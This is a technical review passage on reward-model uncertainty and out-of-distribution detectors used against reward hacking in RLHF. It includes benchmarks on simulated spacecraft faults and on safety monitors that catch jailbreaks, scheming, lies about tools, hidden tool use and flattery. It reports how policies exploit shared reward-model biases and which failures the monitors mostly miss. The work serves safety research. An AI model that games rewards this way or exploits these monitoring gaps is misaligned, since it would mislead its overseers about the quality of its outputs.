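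The reward models differed much more on the answers that best-of-N selected. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't. On average, a model scored its own choice 2.88, models with the same pretraining seed scored it 2.63, and models with other seeds scored it 2.35. An ensemble built from one pretrained model would therefore reveal less than half as much of the overestimate as an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

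The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above an answer from the original policy. N was 64 for summaries and 32 for the assistant task. "Mean − spread" subtracts one standard deviation from the average score.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Same pretraining, mean | Same pretraining, mean − spread | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean − spread |
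|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Using different pretraining seeds helped in every row. Subtracting the spread helped only with the small models on summaries and made results worse elsewhere, so most of the benefit came from averaging out errors specific to individual models. Averaging doesn't require measuring disagreement, so an improvement from an ensemble is not, on its own, evidence that its spread detects unreliable rewards.

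Reinforcement learning exposed the shared errors. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member produced roughly the same share for three of the five members. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the members gave higher rewards to outputs with the change, so the ensemble did not prevent it.

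Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known limitation of ensembles, which estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two outcomes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Different pretraining seeds can't rule this out, because the members still share the same architecture, source of pretraining text and rater labels. If a confident tone misleads the raters, every member will learn to reward it.

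### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Coste and colleagues count a fall in the gold score as reward hacking. By a similar standard, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did well in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. The larger evaluation model's score fell during reinforcement learning only when those ensembles used the smallest reward models. With those models and the weakest KL penalty on summaries, the score dropped to −0.82 for the ensemble and −1.78 for a single model. Under a penalty ten times as strong, it was about −0.4 for both.

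Eisenstein and colleagues also read the answers and used a language model that had not seen the preference data as a second judge. It found more reward hacking than the evaluation model, which was trained on that data. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the gold model is correct by definition, so if it scores lists too highly and the smaller models learn this from its labels, a policy that writes only lists counts as a success.

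The source of the errors may also matter. Coste and colleagues used small reward models and synthetic labels, often with random noise, so many errors may have differed between members. Human preferences contain regular patterns that every member can learn and exaggerate. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, giving it more opportunity to exploit those patterns. They criticise tracking reward during a single training run, because a partly trained policy may not be the best one at its distance from the starting policy.

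I think the results are compatible. Ensembles reduce reward hacking that exploits one member's errors, and this kind of hacking was common in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Neither study gives a reason to expect ensembles to protect against errors that all the members share.

### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

Later work mostly replaces full ensembles with cheaper methods. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

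- **Small heads:** 20 small networks, each of which computes a reward from the features of the same frozen language model.
- **LoRA adapters:** 8 sets of small trainable changes to the language model's weights, each with its own output layer.
- **Dropout:** 20 random masks that switch off some of the features just before the output. The reward comes from how much fine-tuning on preferences has raised the answer's probability.
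- **A Bayesian linear head:** one weighted sum of frozen features, with a formula for the uncertainty in the weights.

The Bayesian head needs no ensemble because the posterior for a linear model is easy to approximate. Let z be the features of an answer, and let z⁺ and z⁻ be those of the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair. The reward is θᵀz, where θ is the fitted list of weights. Its uncertainty has the same form as the distance in the theoretical argument for InfoRM's penalty:

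u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all training pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. For example, suppose that in 100 comparisons the answers differ by 1 in accuracy and by 0.1 in length, with no correlation between the two differences. If λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 101 for accuracy and 2 for length. One unit of accuracy then has an uncertainty of 1/√101 = 0.10, and one unit of length has an uncertainty of 1/√2 = 0.71. The uncertainty is larger for length because the paired answers hardly differed in length.

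The exact approximation gives more weight to comparisons in which the two rewards are close. *RewardUQ* omits these weights so that adding new comparisons to H takes little computation. As a result, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in any pair leaves H unchanged. For fixed features, the uncertainty depends on which answers raters compared but not on which ones they preferred.

The formula can also mislead when applied to a single answer. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison, so its weight stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. This uncertainty raises u even though it doesn't affect which answer is better. When choosing between two answers, it makes more sense to replace z with the difference between their features.

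*RewardUQ* trained these methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Its main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but it did worse than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback.

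The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small heads improved considerably when they used features from a model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. When the starting model was a general-purpose language model, adapters and dropout did better than these heads because they also change the features.

This result reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty because the main score rises when more predictions are correct. A tuned starting model could also make shared errors harder to detect. The heads estimate uncertainty only from their own training comparisons, and H contains none of the 26 million pairs that shaped the features. If the starting model learned from those pairs to treat a confident tone as a sign of quality, all 20 heads inherit the error. *RewardUQ* deliberately tests no reinforcement learning, so its rankings don't show which method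 would detect an optimised policy's answers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an ensemble with other ways of estimating uncertainty on three datasets of rated answers. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers it was most certain about and measured R², the share of variation in those answers' ratings that its predictions explained. The ensemble ranked around tenth of 14 methods, with R² values of 0.395, 0.632 and 0.881 on the three datasets. Keeping a random half gave 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850, while Pan and colleagues' own method reached 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985.

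The ensemble ranked higher by average squared error, between fifth and ninth. On UltraFeedback, the half of the answers it kept had an error of 0.473, compared with 1.481 for a random half. R² improved so little because the ratings varied less among the answers it kept, with a variance of about 1.3 instead of 3.4. The test may also favour methods that predict noise in the ratings, which the spread between members does not measure. Like *RewardUQ*, the comparison has no results from reinforcement learning, and the test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers.

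### What diversity costs

Full ensembles take a lot of compute and memory because every member must score every answer. Five reward models of 7 billion parameters each need 35 billion parameters in memory, and reinforcement learning may require scores for millions of answers. Coste and colleagues consider the compute for fine-tuning several copies relatively small compared with pretraining a larger model, and they found little benefit beyond four members. But Eisenstein and colleagues got the best results from members with different pretraining seeds. An ensemble of five such members requires pretraining five language models, which few developers would do just to get a better detector.

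The table compares the designs. Scoring takes less compute with fewer passes through the large network, but in the designs that need only one pass, all members use the same features.

| Design | Members | Passes through a large network per answer | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | 5 | 5 | Architecture, source of text, preference data |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 5 | 5 | The above and the pretrained weights |
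| LoRA adapters | 8 | 8 | The above, with only small changes to the weights |
| Dropout | 20 masks | 2, including the reference model | All features before the masks |
| Small heads | 20 | 1 | All features |
| Bayesian linear head | 1 | 1 | One set of features |

Adapters save memory, but each one changes the network's calculations and so needs its own pass through the network. *RewardUQ* tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because they need more compute, and tested the small heads on models of up to 32 billion. For features of 4,096 numbers, its 20 heads would have about 11 million weights in total, which is tiny compared with the billions in the model.

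An ensemble whose members share a network can keep some of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three linear heads on one network of 1.3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning against a larger gold model, this design reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, an ensemble that packs its members into one network had a higher R² than a full ensemble on all three datasets, although its squared error was higher on two of them.

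Other substitutes use a single model instead of an ensemble. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) choose questions for raters by drawing a plausible score for each candidate answer from the model's approximate posterior and putting the highest-scoring candidate into the next comparison. Pan and colleagues train one model to predict several quantiles of an answer's rating. They adjust the resulting intervals on held-out data to contain the true rating about 90% of the time, then use each interval's width as the uncertainty. The 90% coverage guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail under a severe shift during policy optimisation.

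## How do the detectors compare on the same inputs?

In published comparisons, the best detector depends on how an input is unusual, and a method that does well on one set of inputs can do badly on another. A small example shows that the detectors can disagree even when each one works as intended.

### Three answers, three detectors

Suppose each answer has two features, u and v, and raters have given numerical scores to 100 answers. (Scores keep the arithmetic simpler than comparisons.) Both features average 0 and are uncorrelated. The standard deviation is 1 for u but only 0.1 for v, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. A linear reward model fits these scores best with a weight of 1 on u and 0 on v. The table shows how the reward model and three detectors score three new answers.

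| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (u, v) | (0.99, 0) | (9.9, 0) | (0, 0.99) |
| Estimated reward | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 98 | 98 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward minus one spread | 0.89 | 8.91 | −0.99 |

Answer A is ordinary, and all three detectors treat it as familiar. They differ on B and C.

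A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps u, the feature that varies most, and rebuilds v as its average, 0, so its error is v². Familiar answers have an average error of 0.01. C stands out because its error is 98 times that average. B has no error because the code stores any value of u exactly, however extreme.

This result depends on the units. If someone measured v in units a hundred times smaller, its standard deviation would be 10 and the autoencoder would keep v instead of u. The errors would become 0.98 for A, 98 for B and 0 for C, against an average of 1 for familiar answers. The autoencoder would now catch B and miss C, although the answers are the same.

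B and C are both 9.9 standard deviations from the mean by Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't depend on the features' units. If the features follow bell curves, only 1% of familiar answers are more than about 3 standard deviations away by this measure, so the detector flags both.

In an ideal Bayesian ensemble of linear reward functions, the weight on u is uncertain by 0.1 after 100 scores and the weight on v by 1, because v hardly varied. The ensemble's spread is 9.9 × 0.1 for B and 0.99 × 1 for C, which is 0.99 in both cases. The spreads match because B's feature value is ten times C's, but the weight it multiplies is only a tenth as uncertain.

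In this linear setting, the spread always equals the Mahalanobis distance times the noise, divided by the square root of the number of scores. The two detectors therefore rank answers identically, but only the spread shrinks with more data. With 10,000 scores from the same distribution, the spreads of B and C would fall to 0.1, while their Mahalanobis distances would stay at 9.9. The spread estimates how far the reward could be off if it really is linear, whereas the distance measures only how unusual the answer is.

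Prediction error would flag none of the three answers here, because the training answers vary in both features, which is enough for a linear predictor to learn its whole target.

### Why B still wins

Two of the three detectors flag B, but B also has by far the highest reward. With a penalty of one spread, B scores 8.91, ten times as much as A. The reward and the spread both grow in proportion to u, so B stays ahead until the penalty reaches ten spreads, when both score 0. A penalty on the squared Mahalanobis distance grows faster than the reward, so it can reverse the order. If the penalty is a tenth of the squared distance, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.10.

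We can't tell from the 100 scores whether B should win. If u follows a bell curve, there is an 87% chance that none of the 100 answers has a u above 3. In that case, two possibilities fit the scores equally well. If the true reward equals u everywhere, B is worth 9.9 and is easily the best answer. If the true reward instead rises until u reaches 3 and then falls just as steeply, as it might if u measured length, B is worth −3.9.

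B's spread of 0.99 doesn't include this uncertainty, because every member of the ensemble is linear. Adding curved reward functions to the ensemble would increase the spread by an amount that depends on which curves the designer considers plausible.

The spread is more informative for C. If the reward is linear, C has about a 16% chance of being better than A, and raters could reduce this uncertainty by scoring more answers in which v is large.

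### Faults in a simulated spacecraft

OOD-RL-Bench, a benchmark that Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the craft's position, movement, tilt and contact with the ground. The detectors learned from 30 normal episodes. Mittag and colleagues then introduced each of nine kinds of fault in 20 test episodes, a third of the way through each episode. Some faults corrupt the sensor readings, and others change how the craft responds to its controls.

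Many scores rise during a normal flight, so a detector can seem to find a fault by giving later steps higher scores. The benchmark therefore compares each score after the fault begins with the score at the same step of a normal flight that used the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 without this control and 0.539 with it.

With the control in place, the mean AUROC over the nine faults was 0.730 for kernel density estimation, 0.720 for ensemble disagreement, 0.705 for the autoencoder and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. The best detector, at 0.874, was an ensemble dynamics model. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, then measures the distance between the actual next state and the closest prediction. The disagreement detector also predicts the next state with several networks, but it compares their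 predictions only with one another.

The winner changed with the fault:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Some readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings shift to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Engine control sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 |
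| Every movement is larger than normal | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.927 |
| Movements gradually grow larger | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.869 |
| Readings arrive late | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.697 |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.636 |

The time-series detector summarises a short window of recent readings, so it detects noise and broken patterns that a single reading may not reveal. Kernel density works when the readings move to values that are rare in normal flight. It also ranked first on the stuck engine control, but Mittag and colleagues warn that it detects the unusual states the craft drifts into as a result, not the broken control itself.

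Late readings are hard to detect because a reading from a few steps ago is still a normal reading. A similar problem occurs in reward models when a good answer is given to the wrong question. A detector that receives only the answer will find nothing unusual, so it has to evaluate the answer together with the prompt.

### From one simulation to six

The July results come from one simulation and one trained policy. A follow-up paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors in six simulations with ten policies each. Its main comparison uses the four faults whose strength could be controlled in all six simulations: noisy sensors, readings that drop to zero, readings that shift to a new range, and stuck controls. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors. The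 numbers in brackets show how many values describe each state.

| Simulation | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (6) | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.904 |
| LunarLander (8) | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.808 | 0.829 | 0.885 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.969 |
| Ant (27) | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.961 |
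| Humanoid (45) | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.981 |
| Breakout (128) | 0.693 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Mean | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.917 |

Kernel density had narrowly led the simpler detectors in July, but now it came last of the five. It beat Mahalanobis distance in the two simulations with the fewest values per state and clearly lost to it in the other four. This pattern would be expected because kernel density needs many nearby examples, although the simulations also differ in other ways. A reward model usually has thousands of features, so kernel density is an unlikely choice there unless the developer compresses them first.

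On average, the autoencoder performed almost the same as ensemble disagreement. Each beat the other in three simulations, and Mahalanobis distance beat both on Humanoid. These differences are small compared with every detector's error rate. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the autoencoder would also have to flag 33% of the normal ones, ensemble disagreement 35%, Mahalanobis distance 39% and kernel density 61%.

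The follow-up's own detector had the highest mean AUROC, 0.958. It compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well a second network predicts the previous one. But a version without the second network had about the same AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner. Much of the advantage came from how Mittag and colleagues processed the scores. For faults of medium strength, averaging the scores over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and correcting for the normal score at each step added 0.009. The gain from averaging was more than ten times the gap between the autoencoder and ensemble disagreement, so a ranking of detectors may partly reflect which ones had their scores processed this way.

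The threshold also affects how quickly a detector raises an alarm. In the July benchmark, the ensemble dynamics model had the best AUROC but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights, and faulty steps rarely exceeded it. The follow-up set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores and had an average delay of 12.5 steps, though its faults and simulations were also different.

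Earlier studies also found that the ranking changes with the task. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two simple control tasks, for example by lengthening a pole or increasing gravity. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, an ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.780 for dropout. On a pendulum task, dropout reached 0.727 and the ensemble 0.619. These are the best results over many altered versions of each task, so they probably overstate typical performance.

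Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tests are too easy because they add independent noise at every step. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors in every image, which may hardly affect a prediction from one step to the next. In their experiments, detectors based on prediction error missed such faults, while their own time-series method found them reliably. In the six simulations of Mittag and colleagues, which did not focus on such faults, the same method scored 0.905, slightly below the ensemble dynamics model.

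### Unfamiliar conversations

The closest comparison for language models concerns safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether OOD detectors can catch the failures that such a classifier misses. Because existing classifiers may have seen almost any known failure in training, they trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests for these seven.

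They combined the scores by adding a multiple of the OOD score to the classifier's score. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceeded it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations each method caught with the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2.

| Unsafe conversations | Classifier alone | Ensemble of classifiers | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
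|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
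| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published mean | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published mean includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Without them, recall is about 7 points lower for every method, but the gain from adding both detectors is slightly larger, at 7.9 points.

Perplexity here comes from a language model trained on the safe conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute its uneven results to averaging over words. Extreme flattery contains many unexpected words, which raise its perplexity. A lie about a failed tool may take only one sentence in a long, otherwise normal conversation. For example, if 10 words out of 500 each have a log probability 6 nats lower than usual, the average log probability falls by only 0.12 nats per word.

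For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted the classifier's internal activations in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with flattery or controlling advice were near this line, while those with tools or insecure code were further away. They report that the detector helped most with the conversations furthest from the line.

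This is true only in relative terms. The plot comes from a different model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. For that model, adding the detector raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. If insecure code were far from the training data in the classifier's activations, the detector should have caught much more than 3% of it. A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate such distances because it leaves out the other directions, and the combined score may also give the distance too little weight.

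The ensemble did worse than a single classifier, but its score is the maximum of five classifiers' scores, so this result doesn't test whether disagreement between them is a good detector. If the five classifiers give a conversation unsafe probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, they disagree a lot, but the maximum is only 0.30. Feng and colleagues found that the five outputs were highly correlated, so their spread might not have helped much either.

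The size of the improvement depended on the model and the threshold. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding both detectors raised the published mean only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect their training settings did not suit this model. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Mahalanobis distance added about 1 point when the threshold allowed 0.5% false positives and 12 points when it allowed 2%.

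More varied training data can help more than a detector. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of input and tested them on the seventh. For the 9-billion-parameter model, mean recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%. Some of the gain probably comes from overlap between the test sets, since two of them involve misused tools. The detectors still did better on jailbreaks, flattery and controlling advice, and no method caught more than 2% of the insecure code.

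### False alarms in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance, 98.4%.

Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless translation but only 1.8% of the insecure code. The change of language altered the activations far more than the security flaw did.

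Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. False alarms fell to 7.6%, and mean recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

A few examples can have a large effect because the covariance depends on squared deviations. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and being in Swahili shifts a conversation by 100 in that direction. The shift adds about 10,000 to the conversation's squared distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set raises the variance from 1 to about 21, which cuts the added squared distance to about 480. According to Feng and colleagues, typical distances in their experiments were between 50 and 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 480 may hardly be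 noticeable.

The larger variance applies to every conversation that differs in this direction, including harmful ones. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so we don't know whether the repaired detector would still help catch them.

Feng and colleagues' method had far fewer false alarms than the others, on only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. It added to the classifier's score a language model's uncertainty about whether a conversation followed a set of written principles. The published mean rose to 41.2%, but recall fell slightly with the smallest Qwen model.

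### What carries over to reward models

Developers make both safety classifiers and reward models by adding an output layer to a pretrained language model and training it on labelled examples, so MOOD's results about features are likely to carry over to reward models. Mahalanobis distance gave a mean recall of 44.8% with the trained classifier's activations and 39.4% with the original pretrained model's. Yu and colleagues similarly found that prediction error works better on a reward model's features than on a random network's.

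The recall figures in MOOD are a poor guide for reward models, partly because its detectors were trained only on safe conversations. Any unsafe conversation differs somewhat from that training data, so some of the gain may come from detecting ordinary unsafe content. Preference data include rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so a detector that uses all of them as its reference would classify a typical bad answer as in-distribution.

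The Swahili repair is also riskier for a reward model. Adding 20 unrated Swahili answers would stop the alarms without making the rewards any more certain, as happens when unlabelled answers are added to an autoencoder's training set.

The most useful lesson from the simulations is to compare each score with a suitable baseline. If a policy's answers get longer during training, an OOD score that depends on length will rise even when nothing is wrong. Comparing answers to the same prompts that are also similar in length would remove this effect, much as Mittag and colleagues compared flights at the same step.

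The success of the ensemble dynamics model does not carry over to reward models for chatbots. Its detector can compare the predicted next state with the true one as soon as the simulation produces it, but checking a predicted reward requires someone to judge the chatbot's answer.

The simulations also don't test whether a detector can identify a wrong reward. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards in the recorded data, the scores of all 15 detectors stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses the reward. Neither benchmark tests disagreement among reward models, because the members of the simulations' ensemble predict states and MOOD's ensemble uses the maximum instead of the spread.

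No published study appears to compare autoencoders, density models and ensembles on the same reward model. *RewardUQ* comes close, because it compares several ensembles with a Bayesian linear head that computes a distance much like Mahalanobis distance. But none of the existing methods it reviews (ensembles, Bayesian approximations, models that predict their own variance, and margins between rewards) measures reconstruction error or input density. Pan and colleagues compare ensembles, dropout and prediction intervals, and find that the existing methods perform inconsistently across datasets and metrics.

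A fair comparison would give every detector the same preference data and, where possible, the same features. It would also need new human judgements of both the answers the detectors flag and those they pass. Without these judgements, it could measure only which detector best identifies unfamiliar answers.

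## Is an unfamiliar input one whose reward is wrong?

Reward models often score unfamiliar inputs correctly, and they can score familiar ones wrongly. In several published experiments, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have been little better than guessing at finding the wrong rewards.

### Four cases

Call a reward right if it matches the judgement of a careful rater who has time to check the answer. Familiarity, relative to the preference data, and correctness then combine in four ways:

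| | Reward right | Reward wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A correct, plainly written answer to a common question | A confident but mistaken answer, of a kind that raters preferred because they didn't check it |
| Unfamiliar | A correct answer in Swahili that gets the same score as its English version | A padded 3,000-word answer that scores highly because longer answers won in training |

Reconstruction error, prediction error and density measure only familiarity, so at best they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows). Ensemble spread can sometimes separate inputs whose reward is right from those whose reward is wrong (the columns). The next table shows the score to expect from each measure and splits the familiar but wrong case by cause.

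| Case | Reconstruction error, prediction error or density | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | Low | Low |
| Familiar, wrong because labels were few or noisy | Low | Often high |
| Familiar, wrong because the labels share a bias | Low | Low |
| Unfamiliar, right | High, a false alarm | Low if the members agree |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | High if the features change | High if the members extrapolate differently |

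The false alarms can be numerous, as they were for the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD.

### A bias in every label

Suppose a correct but hesitant answer is worth 2 and a mistaken but confident one is worth 1. The raters don't check facts, and they add 1.5 for confidence, so they choose as if the answers were worth 2 and 2.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the mistaken answer 62% of the time. With enough comparisons, every member of an ensemble learns to predict 62%, and the spread of their predictions shrinks towards zero. Both answers are typical of the preference data, so the other detectors give them low anomaly scores too.

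A better detector could not solve this with the same data. If a second group of raters checked every fact and really did value confidence that much, their labels would have exactly the same probabilities as the first group's. Any score that depends only on the answers and labels would therefore behave identically for both groups, even though the reward is wrong only for the first.

New comparisons from the same raters don't reveal the bias either, so someone has to check the facts. The reward model predicts that the raters will choose the mistaken answer 62% of the time, and they do, which makes the model look perfectly calibrated.

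### How often are unfamiliar rewards wrong?

In the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, which used the same OpenAssistant model as Yu and colleagues, accuracy was 72.3% on familiar English pairs and 65.7% on pairs with translated answers. Suppose a detector could recognise translated answers perfectly, and we gave it 1,000 pairs of each kind. It would flag 343 of the 620 wrong rankings, or 55%, but also 657 of the 1,380 right ones, or 48%. Its AUROC would be 1.0 for finding unfamiliar answers and only 0.54 for finding wrong rankings. (Some of the wrong rankings may be cases where raters disagree, which no detector of either kind could predict.)

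Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide a broader set of measurements. They compared two types of reward model, training both on the same comparisons and from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. An explicit reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the language model's features. An implicit one uses the language model's own probabilities:

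r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the language model after training on preferences, π_ref is the model before that training, and β is a constant. The dropout method in *RewardUQ* uses this type of reward.

The table combines the two studies. The last column gives the AUROC that a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would achieve at finding wrong rankings. It is calculated as above from each pair of accuracies, assuming equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

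| Trained on | Unfamiliar pairs | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | AUROC for wrong rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Translated prompts | 72.3 | 70.3 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | Translated answers | 72.3 | 65.7 | 0.54 |
| Chat, explicit | Paraphrased or translated answers | 75.2 | 66.5 | 0.55 |
| Chat, explicit | Mathematics and code | 75.2 | 62.1 | 0.58 |
| Chat, implicit | Paraphrased or translated answers | 64.6 | 60.2 | 0.52 |
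| Chat, implicit | Mathematics and code | 64.6 | 72.0 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics, explicit | Differently worded mathematics | 97.1 | 98.8 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, explicit | Chat and code | 97.1 | 50.5 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, implicit | Differently worded mathematics | 97.2 | 51.5 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, implicit | Chat and code | 97.2 | 51.7 | 0.80 |

Unfamiliarity is a good warning sign when a reward model is excellent on familiar inputs and useless on unfamiliar ones, as in the last three rows. It is a poor warning sign for reward models trained on chat, because they make many mistakes on familiar inputs. In two rows, accuracy was higher on the unfamiliar pairs, perhaps partly because those pairs were easier. Even so, a developer who discarded them would have lost the more reliable rewards.

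The rows on differently worded mathematics show that reliability also depends on the type of reward model. The explicit models ranked these pairs almost perfectly, while the implicit ones did little better than guessing. A density model fitted to the text of the training data would give an answer the same score for both types of reward model, so its scores could not accurately predict the reliability of both.

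Razin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at one training step. If the language model's features stay fixed, a step on one comparison changes the explicit reward of a new answer by

Δr = η g × h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the features of the new, chosen and rejected answers, η is the step size, and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The reward rises if the new answer's features are more like those of the chosen answer, whatever its wording. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which words the answers share. Raising the reward of a chosen answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

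One experiment compared explicit and implicit reward models on statements that a chatbot could agree or disagree with. The training data used four hand-written ways of agreeing, which were always preferred, and four of disagreeing. Both types of model learned these preferences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always preferred the disagreeing response.

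### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

An inaccurate reward does less harm if the reward model gives it suitably low confidence. Expected calibration error measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average gap between the two across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a group has 100 predictions with a confidence of 80% and 80 are right, its gap is zero.

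In the translation experiment, the reward model's calibration error was 14.5% on familiar pairs, 10.8% with translated prompts and 20.0% with translated answers. Unfamiliar prompts thus slightly improved the model's calibration, while unfamiliar answers worsened it.

LeVine and colleagues then varied how unfamiliar the answers were by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. As they scrambled the answers more, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text, though they acknowledge that the original preference may no longer apply to nearly random words. Light scrambling is a problem for detectors because slightly unfamiliar answers had the most misleading confidence and were also the hardest to detect. Translated answers behaved like lightly scrambled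 ones. A detection threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs also passed 71% of pairs with translated answers.

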